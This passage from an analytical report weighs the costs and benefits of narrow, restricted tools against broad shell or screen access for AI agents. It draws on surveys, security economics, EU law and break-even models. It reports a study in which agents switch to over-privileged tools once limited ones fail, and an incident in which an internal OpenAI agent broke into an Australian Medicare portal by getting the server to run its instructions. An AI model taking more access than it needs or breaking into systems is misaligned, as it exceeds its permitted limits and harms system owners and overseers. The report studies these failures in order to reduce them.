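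These methods can be combined. The shop could give its agent an account that can't change bank details, let it read most records freely, and use a proxy to check the few operations that move money or delete data. Suppose four operations need these checks, and each check takes a day to build and costs 200 dollars a year to maintain, on top of the sandbox already budgeted for general access. Building them costs 3,200 dollars, or 1,067 a year over three years, and maintenance adds 800 a year. If the agent loses 5% of its tasks instead of 10%, the lost tasks cost 12,500 dollars a year. The total extra cost is 14,367 dollars a year, compared with 37,133 for 12 narrow tools.

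If this arrangement reduced the yearly chance of a serious incident by the same 5 percentage points as the narrow tools, the break-even loss would be about 287,000 dollars, compared with 743,000 for the narrow tools. But it probably protects less well, because it has no ownership check and leaves more operations open. If it reduced the chance by only 2 points, the break-even loss would be about 718,000 dollars, almost the same as for the narrow tools.

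## How cost affects what organisations adopt

Vendors mostly publish tools in the form that takes them the least work. Mastouri and colleagues found that of the 87 official MCP servers built entirely on a vendor's web API, 73.6% expose every tool by default. The 23 servers with a setting to switch some tools off are larger, with a median of 35 tools compared with 16. This suggests that vendors add the setting when the list gets too long for a model to handle well, and that safety is at most a secondary reason.

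Authentication follows a similar pattern. Of the servers, 48.3% use API keys and another 17.2% use bearer tokens, both of which work for anyone who presents them. Only 10.3% use OAuth, which issues temporary tokens. A developer can support an API key with one line in a settings file, but OAuth needs a login page and code to collect and renew tokens.

These figures are only a proxy for how much access agents have. Some services issue API keys with narrow permissions, and an OAuth token can be very broad. About half the servers (50.6%) run only as a program on the user's computer, where a stored key is the obvious choice. The servers come from a July 2025 catalogue, so the proportions may have changed since.

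### What firms report about their agents

Surveys show more directly what firms do, but companies that sell access controls paid for most of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance ran another survey in September and October 2025 for the identity software company Strata, which published some of the results (Strata Identity, 2026).

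| What respondents reported | Share | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents often get more access than they need | 74% | Aembit |
| The organisation can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's | 68% | Aembit |
| Agents use shared service accounts | 43% | Aembit |
| Agents operate under a person's identity | 31% | Aembit |
| Agents log in with static API keys | 44% | Strata |
| Staff can trace agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment | 28% | Strata |

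Aembit and Strata both benefit if agents' access looks out of control. The 74% figure also reflects opinion, and respondents may have differed over how much access an agent needs. The figures on shared accounts and API keys are more reliable because they concern facts that an IT department can look up. The 44% for API keys is close to the 48.3% that Mastouri and colleagues found by reading code.

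Some firms rely more on logging than on prevention. In Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which appears to describe the Aembit survey, 39% of respondents said they relied only on logs and after-the-event monitoring for some sensitive actions. Many also used written policies and human approval.

The best independent figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), which found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of those had any practices for managing its security risks and, according to Alston Privacy, a third had no plans to introduce any. The survey asked about AI in general, so some of these firms may only have been considering a chatbot that can't take actions.

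### Where the costs favour each interface

By the break-even reasoning used for the shop, narrow tools are most worthwhile when an agent repeats a few operations many times and mistakes are expensive. Payments and health records seem good examples. General access should be more common when tasks vary too much for anyone to list the operations in advance, as in software development and research.

Google chose narrow APIs for teams with predictable work and a shell for a few others. This fits the prediction well, although the teams consist of human engineers. Because the same company made both choices, differences in budget or attitudes to security are unlikely to explain why the choices differ.

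Software development also fits this pattern, since GitHub's Copilot has terminal access by default. Broad access is also common on ordinary work computers. Security Magazine reported that 92% of organisations in a survey by the security company Semperis had AI on at least some local machines, where it could reach encryption keys and server login keys. OpenAI had an internal research agent that could send its own requests to outside websites, with consequences described below.

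The evidence from payments is mixed. Cashfree and PayPal both offer agents separate operations instead of a shell, as one would expect from the costs. But most of Cashfree's tools only pass requests on, and PayPal has more than 2,000 tools, not just a few. Merchants may add their own limits in private code.

Health care fits this pattern less well. In November 2026 OpenAI launched agents that operate healthcare software through its screens (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). Screen control is a form of general access, since the agent can click on anything its account allows. The launch also included more than 20 plugins for particular healthcare products, which are closer to ordinary tools (Pennic, 2026, *HLTH26*). A product launch doesn't show how many hospitals use either option or how tightly they restrict the agents' accounts.

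Engineering cost could still explain the choice of screen control. Mistakes with health records are serious, but the work may involve dozens of programs from different suppliers, some without a usable API. An agent that can operate a screen doesn't need a wrapper for any of them. The number of different operations may therefore affect what firms adopt more than how serious a mistake would be.

### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

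A firm could try to avoid choosing between narrow and broad tools by giving an agent both and relying on it to use the narrow ones when they are enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, health care and business, and ran 11 models through them.

Each scenario had one task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three of the tools had limited access and three had more. For example, an agent answering a question about someone's calendar might choose between a tool that only reads the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the limited tools were sufficient.

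The researchers then made the limited tools fail temporarily, with problems such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns to retry, try another limited tool or use a more powerful one. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had a limited one left to try.

The table shows six of the models. The overall rates for the last four follow from the rates Yang and colleagues give for each type of risk.

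| Model | Over-privileged, all scenarios | Scenarios about bypassing a safety check | Scenarios about affecting more people or systems than necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

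Six of the 11 models exceeded 30%, but the best ones rarely took more access than they needed. Claude and GPT-5.2 now have successors, which may do better still.

GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool unnecessarily in 53 scenarios, mostly after a limited tool had failed. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 of them, switched after trying one limited tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. An unreliable wrapper could therefore undermine the purpose of narrow tools if the agent also has a broad one, which gives firms another reason to pay for maintenance.

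Excessive access was among the most frequent in infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a server. Claude took too much access in 7.1% of these tasks and in none of the business scenarios. If the cost argument is right, firms are also likely to grant general access for infrastructure work.

Telling models to prefer limited tools and to retry before switching reduced the problem, but less so once tools started failing. Training was more effective. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded it for completing tasks with limited tools. Its rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than one percentage point.

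Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A firm therefore can't assume that a model with a good safety record will also avoid over-privileged tools.

The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because every scenario offered unnecessary power and made the limited tools fail. But the scenarios had no attacker. Even a model that never overreaches on its own might do so if someone deceives it, and a narrow tool's limits would still apply.

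### Incidents in which broad access mattered

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

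Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, so the known losses are the exposed files and officials' time.

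Narrow tools would probably have prevented the breach, but only if they were very strict. A tool that accepted only a year, a region and a type of medical service, and built the request to the portal itself, would have left the agent nowhere to put its instructions to the server. A scoped credential would have made no difference, because the agent didn't need a credential. A list of permitted websites might not have helped either, since an official statistics portal is a sensible place to research medical spending.

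Such tools would have been expensive for this kind of work, because a research agent may need hundreds of sources and nobody can list them all before the research starts. OpenAI responded with more monitoring, so that staff can stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Monitoring lets the agent keep its broad access, but it depends on someone noticing a problem in time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the June breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. A strict reporting tool could have logged a rejected call on the day of the attempt.

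Better security on the portal could also have prevented the breach, regardless of which tools the agent had. The Australian government, rather than OpenAI, bore part of the cost, which weakens an AI developer's incentive to pay for narrow tools.

The attack that made agents publish private GitHub projects is a simpler case. Either a tool that could only read issues in one named project or a narrower token would have prevented it, and neither would have taken much engineering work. But the attack was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how much firms lose to such attacks.

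### Why firms may still choose general access

Organisations pay for the engineering work up front and may never see its benefit. Under the assumptions used for the shop, it has to spend 28,800 dollars on 12 narrow tools before any of them handles a customer. If the tools cut the yearly chance of a serious incident by 5 percentage points, they have only about a one-in-seven chance of preventing an incident over three years. Even if they did prevent one, the manager who paid for them would see only that no incident had occurred.

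Past incidents may not persuade a manager either. Among UK businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was zero, according to DSIT. Only about 5% put the cost at 4,000 pounds or more. Among medium and large businesses, about 5% put it at 10,000 pounds or more. These sums are far smaller than the shop's break-even loss of about 743,000 dollars.

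However, most of those attacks were phishing, and few would have involved an agent with access to a payment system. DSIT also cautions that very expensive incidents are too rare and varied for a survey of this size to measure well. Such incidents are the main reason to buy narrow tools, so a firm that judges by its own experience will probably undervalue the tools.

The cost of approval prompts depends on how carefully people read them, although they look like a cheap substitute for narrow tools because many agent programs already include them. If the shop's staff approved one action for each of its 50,000 yearly tasks and spent 15 seconds on each, approvals would cost 6,250 dollars a year at 30 dollars an hour. That is about half the engineering difference between narrow tools and sandboxed general access. If they spent two minutes checking the order and the payment, approvals would cost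 50,000 dollars a year, more than the whole extra cost of narrow tools. In practice, people may choose the quicker check, which would help to explain the 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

Firms can also plan to stop an agent after it misbehaves. In the survey that Aembit sponsored, 49% of organisations disabled an agent's identity or revoked its tokens to contain a problem, and 42% shut down the environment it was running in. Only 33% changed its access rules in real time. Switching off an agent takes almost no preparation, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made.

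Small firms have a further reason to choose general access, because they have fewer tasks over which to spread the fixed costs. For the shop, the difference in engineering cost alone is $2.43 a task at 5,000 tasks a year and about 2.4 cents a task at 500,000.

No survey in this group measured adoption of narrow tools by company size, but the DSIT figures on other security work are a useful proxy. Only 21% of UK businesses with fewer than ten staff had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 76% of large ones. Similarly, 12% of the smallest businesses and 48% of large ones reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Large businesses also had more reason to do this work, since 69% reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest.

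Adoption also seems to depend on the kind of work a measure requires. Across all UK businesses, 73% restricted administrator rights, which often just means changing a setting, but only 30% monitored users' activity, which takes continuing effort. Narrow tools take both initial and continuing effort, so fewer firms would probably adopt them than restrict accounts.

### Explanations other than cost

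Some firms may give agents broad access because they don't know what the agents can do. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 agents without official approval, and a security team can't compare the costs of two interfaces for an agent it doesn't know about.

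Complete ignorance is less common. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 5% of security leaders didn't know whether agents were running in their systems, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. The 74% who told the Cloud Security Alliance that agents often get too much access evidently knew about the problem.

In the same survey, 32% of firms weren't certain how much time it took to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent. These firms can't have chosen broad access by carefully comparing labour costs, though a vague belief that narrow access is expensive could have led them to the same choice.

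Responsibility for agents' access is also unclear. Security teams were in charge of it at 28% of organisations, development teams at 21%, IT departments at 19% and access management specialists at only 9%. A development team with a deadline may leave an agent's permissions to somebody else, even when restricting them would take an hour.

Speed to market is harder to separate from cost, because three days spent on a tool also delay the launch by up to three days. But firms often don't narrow the access once the product is running and they can see what it uses, which suggests that speed isn't their main reason for leaving it broad. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that they used only 1% of their permissions, though many of those accounts have nothing to do with AI.

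Nearly all of GitHub's automated workflows had more permissions than they needed, which is similar evidence that labour isn't the only obstacle. A developer can restrict a workflow's permissions with a few lines in a settings file. Working out which permissions it needs takes longer, so labour may still play a part. But developers have a reason to leave permissions broad even when restricting them takes almost no work, because a missing permission stops the workflow at once and extra ones usually cause no trouble.

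A supplier can also raise a firm's costs by offering only a broad API key, because the firm then has to build the limits itself. In its *Survey* of business software buyers, Okta urges software makers to replace "all-or-nothing" API keys with permissions for particular tasks and resources. Okta sells products that would benefit from this change, but its complaint matches what Mastouri and colleagues found in the vendors' code.

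Coding agents may help distinguish between these explanations. They are greatly reducing the work of writing wrappers, but they do little to clarify who is responsible for permissions or to get suppliers to offer narrower keys. If labour is the main obstacle, narrow tools should become more common, starting at firms with many similar tasks. If broad access remains just as common, the other explanations will be more plausible.

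## Whether the market will pay for the safer interface

Coding agents make narrow tools cheaper to build, but firms still have to decide whether to pay the remaining cost. The economics of computer security gives several reasons to expect that many firms will spend too little on them.

### The alignment tax

The term "safety tax" comes from the older "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces that term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where an aligned system is one that tries to do what its user wants. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* treats the terms as synonyms and adds that the cost can be money, developers' time, extra computing or worse performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

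Narrow tools don't change what a model tries to do, so they impose an alignment tax only in a loose sense. But Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the tax into three kinds, and all three apply to narrow tools.

| Kind of tax | For an aligned model | For the shop's 12 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Worse results than the unaligned model | 5,000 lost tasks a year, costing $25,000 |
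| Development | Researchers' time, computing, pay for human feedback | $12,133 a year for building and maintenance |
| Time to deployment | Months spent aligning a model before release | 26 extra working days, if one programmer builds everything |

The shop's budget left out the cost of delay. A delay of 26 working days lasts about 36 calendar days. If the agent would have saved 4 dollars on each of 137 daily tasks, the delay costs almost 20,000 dollars, or 6,600 a year over three years. That is nearly as much as the yearly difference in build cost. The shop can avoid most of the cost of delay by launching with tools for the most common requests and adding the others later.

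Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to restore the lost performance. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. This measure doesn't work for a missing tool, because an agent with no way to refund a different card will fail however often it tries. The cost of staff time is a better measure in that case.

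Development taxes can fall with practice. OpenAI's alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months because it reused code and data. A firm's second set of narrow tools should also take less time than its first.

### What buyers can see

Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He draws partly on the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

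Tools for agents could have the same problem. A refund server that checks who owns the order and one that forwards every request may offer tools with the same name and description. A buyer who can't tell them apart has no reason to pay more for the safer one, so its developer can't recover the cost of the check.

*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post, objects that sellers of security know as little as buyers do. It cites research commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. Both accounts partly fit narrow tools. A developer knows whether a tool checks the amount of a refund, but neither the developer nor the buyer knows how many bad refunds the check will prevent.

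The information gap is probably shrinking. Many official MCP servers have public code, and a coding agent can read it and report whether a tool checks ownership. Buyers who would never have read the code themselves can then see whether the work was careful. An agent can't do this check when a vendor runs the server on its own computers and keeps the code private.

Anderson shows how independent certificates, the usual remedy when buyers cannot judge quality themselves, can fail. Under the "Orange Book" scheme, the US government evaluated products that it relied on. A later European scheme made vendors pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria copied this. Vendors then had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and did not find the approach satisfactory in any of them. A certificate for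 agent tools would have the same weakness if vendors chose and paid the examiner.

### Losses that fall on other people

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare this to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear all the consequences.

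The shop has the same incentive. Suppose an incident would do $1 million of damage, $600,000 to the shop and $400,000 to its customers through stolen personal data. Narrow tools that cut the yearly chance of an incident by 5 percentage points would prevent $50,000 of expected damage a year, more than their extra cost of $37,133. But the shop itself would save only $30,000, less than the tools' extra cost.

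### Competition from agents with general access

Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, especially where customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used. Leike cautions that the products also differed in other ways.

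This argument is strongest for companies that sell agents. If one support agent completes 10% more requests than another, a buyer can see the difference in a week's trial, but probably can't tell from it which agent is more likely to cause a serious incident next year.

The shop is under less pressure, because its customers mostly choose it for its goods. Narrow tools add 74 cents to the cost of each task, including the cost of lost tasks. A terminal agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 56 cents per task in the ServiceNow study, so narrow tools would more than double the cost, to about $1.30. A support worker costs $5 per task, so a shop that is replacing manual work keeps most of the saving even with narrow tools.

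Platform companies also have a reason to make broad access easy. Anderson explains that when early leaders tend to dominate a market, it is rational to release a product quickly and fix its security later. Platform companies compete for outside developers, who dislike security rules that make their work harder. This may be one reason most official MCP servers expose all their tools by default.

### Reasons to pay anyway

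A bank or hospital group can refuse to buy an agent until the vendor shows it the code, the test results and a sample log. Such a buyer relies on its own inspection, as the US government did under the Orange Book. Smaller customers benefit too if the vendor sells everyone the same product.

Vendors can also spread the cost of a tool over many customers. If Square spent 20 days at 800 dollars a day on a refund tool with an adjustable cap, it would cost 16,000 dollars, or 16 dollars for each of 1,000 merchants, compared with 2,400 dollars for the shop's own tool. But Anderson notes that competition pushes the price of software towards the cost of one more copy, which is almost nothing. A small company that sells only tools might never recover the 16,000 dollars, while a payment company could recover it through its ordinary fees.

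Good logs are useful even if no serious incident happens. On the earlier assumptions, labelled logs save the shop about 3,300 dollars a year in review time, and they help staff settle disputes with customers. Managers can see these benefits, so they are easier to pay for than a reduction in risk. But a proxy can also produce useful logs, so these benefits support logging more than they support building 12 separate tools.

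A small interface is also easier to secure than a large one. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs and an attacker who finds one of them in a year of part-time testing. A defender with 10,000 times as many hours finds 100,000 bugs, but has only a 10% chance of finding the attacker's. One solution is to make the security-critical part small enough that the defender can find every bug in it. A reviewer can check all of `refund_order`, but not everything an agent might do with a shell.

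### The Gordon-Loeb model

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a firm should spend on security. Let v be the chance of a breach at the current level of security and L the loss from a breach, so that the expected loss is v × L. If the firm spends a further z dollars, the chance falls to S(z, v). Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, gives the net benefit as:

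```
net benefit = (v - S(z, v)) × L - z
```

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

```
-(∂S/∂z) × L = 1
```

In the model, spending more always lowers the chance of a breach, but each dollar lowers it less than the one before. Enough money can bring the chance as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary manufacturer. A breach of one set of its data would cost 100 million dollars and has a 20% chance of happening. Spending z million dollars reduces that chance to 20% / (1 + z).

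| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $20 million | |
| $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 6.7% | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| $4 million | 4% | $4 million | $1 million |

The fourth million only just pays for itself, so the firm should stop at 4 million dollars, which is 20% of the original expected loss. Greater vulnerability doesn't always justify more spending. In the same example, the firm should spend only 3 million dollars to protect equally valuable data with an 80% chance of a breach, because each dollar is assumed to reduce that chance faster.

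Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They proved it for two families of S. One of them is:

```
S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β
```

Here α and β describe how effective the spending is. Solving for the best z, and then for the largest share of the expected loss it can reach, gives:

```
largest share = (β / (β + 1))^(β + 1)
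```

This is 25% when β is 1, as in the manufacturer's example, and approaches 36.8% as β grows. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions.

Willemson found exceptions by considering threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum b:

```
S(z, v) = v × (1 - z/b)^k   for spending below b, and 0 from b upwards
```

The largest share is now ((k - 1) / k)^(k - 1). It is close to 50% when k is just above 2, and Willemson shows that a slightly altered function gives the same result under all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If k is just above 1, the share is close to 100%, but this requires dropping a technical condition about the smoothness of S.

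### Whether agents fit the model

Narrow tools resemble Willemson's exceptions in that a fixed sum can remove a threat completely. Once the shop has paid to move its API key to a place the agent can't reach, the agent can no longer leak it.

Spending half the money may also buy very little protection, since six of the 12 tools would do little good while the agent still had a shell. The shop gets most of the protection by taking the shell away. It could do that after building six tools but would then lose more tasks. Gordon and Loeb's model also has no fixed costs, whereas the shop has to set up credentials and logging before its first tool protects anything.

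The 37% limit can therefore mislead a firm that has only two options. Suppose general access gives the shop a 10% yearly chance of a 900,000-dollar incident, for an expected loss of 90,000 dollars. Narrow tools cut the chance to 5% at an extra cost of 37,133 dollars. This cost is 41% of the expected loss, above the limit, but the tools are worth buying because they reduce the expected loss by 45,000 dollars.

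The limit makes more sense once the shop considers cheaper options. A proxy with a few checks cost 14,367 dollars a year in the earlier example. If it cut the chance of an incident by 3 points, it would prevent 27,000 dollars of expected loss. The net gain would be 12,633 dollars, compared with 7,867 for the narrow tools. The options show diminishing returns, because the cheap checks provide more than half of the narrow tools' protection for well under half the cost.

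The largest obstacle to using the model is that the shop doesn't know v, L or how far the tools reduce the risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* says the model's main limitations are that v and L are hard to estimate. Still, as a rough check, spending 37,133 dollars a year would stay within the model's 37% limit only if the expected yearly loss under general access were at least 101,000 dollars.

Gordon and colleagues later included losses to outsiders. The limit then applies to everyone's expected loss, so the best amount is higher for society than for the firm.

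### Prices, insurance and contracts

There is little public evidence of what buyers pay, and no published sales figures seem to separate narrow tools from other software for agents. Okta, Aembit and Arcade all sell products that manage or supply agents' access, so there is some demand, but a firm might buy one mainly to simplify logins. Anderson observes that managers often choose big-name suppliers, even for products they know are poor, because it lowers the risk of being fired. Vendors' market forecasts are even weaker evidence, because vendors benefit from predicting growth and can define the market broadly.

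A price difference between two servers that are identical except that one limits its arguments would be much better evidence, as would an insurance discount. If an insurer covered a 743,000-dollar loss and believed that narrow tools cut the yearly chance of that loss by 5 percentage points, it would expect to pay out about 37,000 dollars less each year. If it passed all of that on to the shop, the discount would cover the whole extra cost of the tools.

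The insurer doesn't know the true reduction either, but it can ask simple questions, such as whether the agent has a shell and whether refunds have a daily limit. It also has good reason to check the answers, because it pays for the losses. Anderson mentions that insurers' laboratories already test equipment for their member companies. Insurance could also make matters worse if a policy covers agents' mistakes at the same price whatever access they have, because the shop then has less reason to prevent them. A policy that excludes agents' mistakes has the opposite effect, because the shop bears the loss itself.

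In Europe, some contracts will have to cover agents' tools. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law, revises Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act. The article requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company supplying tools for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This gives buyers a legal reason to ask what a tool does. However, the rule exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, which probably include many MCP servers.

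### What the law requires

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of log that narrow tools produce. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks. Under Article 19, providers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for firms that use the systems. The Digital Omnibus left all three articles unchanged.

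These duties don't require narrow tools. A proxy that records every request might satisfy Article 12 even if the agent can do anything its key allows. Other articles come closer to requiring limits. Under Article 9, providers must eliminate or reduce known risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and under Article 15, systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. A provider could meet both requirements with narrow tools, but it could also choose other measures.

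The rules have also been delayed by the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

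The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III covers areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The Act gives providers in those areas a reason to keep a system's job narrow, because a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task" can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. Narrow tools alone wouldn't qualify a system for the exemption, which depends on what the system is for. But they could help a provider show that an agent that sorts job applications by date can't also reject applicants.

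American rules hardly affect the shop's tools. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Reuters reports that six technology companies agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. None of these measures governs how a shop that uses another company's model designs its tools, though an auditor might ask an AI developer how it limits its own internal agents.

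### Liability, standards and tools from vendors

The table compares changes that could make the shop more willing to buy narrow tools. It assumes that the shop now bears 60% of the damage from an incident and that the tools cut the yearly chance of one by 5 percentage points. In the last row, each vendor's tool takes the shop half a day to set up and costs 200 dollars a year to maintain.

| | Extra yearly cost | Total damage per incident at which the shop would buy |
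|---|---|---|
| No change | $37,133 | $1.24 million |
| The shop is liable for all the damage | $37,133 | $743,000 |
| A shared standard halves the build cost of the tools | $32,333 | $1.08 million |
| Vendors supply 8 of the 12 tools | $28,600 | $953,000 |

Liability has the largest effect on whether the market will pay for the safer interface, and cash machines are a precedent. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

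Liability works less well if the firm can't pay for the damage its agent does. A shop with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Firms may also use contracts to pass the risk to customers. And if the victim has to prove what the agent did, a firm with poor logs may be harder to sue than one with good logs. Making the firm prove that its agent acted properly, as American banks had to do, would give it a reason to keep good logs.

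A shared standard could define how to set a cap, check ownership and record a refusal. Developers could then reuse code and tests, and buyers could compare products more easily. The standard might arrive late, like the European ones, or let vendors choose lenient examiners. It might also cover only what is easy to check, such as whether a server lets buyers switch tools off, and leave out the arguments passed to those tools.

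A shop that uses a vendor's tools doesn't have to write its own, but the default settings matter a great deal. If Square shipped a refund tool with a $10,000 cap, many merchants would probably never lower it. A flaw in the tool would also expose every merchant using it at once.

The 28,600 dollars in the last row includes 25,000 for lost tasks. If the vendors' tools also covered enough extra requests to halve that loss, the extra cost would fall to 16,100 dollars a year. The shop would then buy narrow tools once an incident could do about 537,000 dollars of damage, a lower threshold than under full liability alone.
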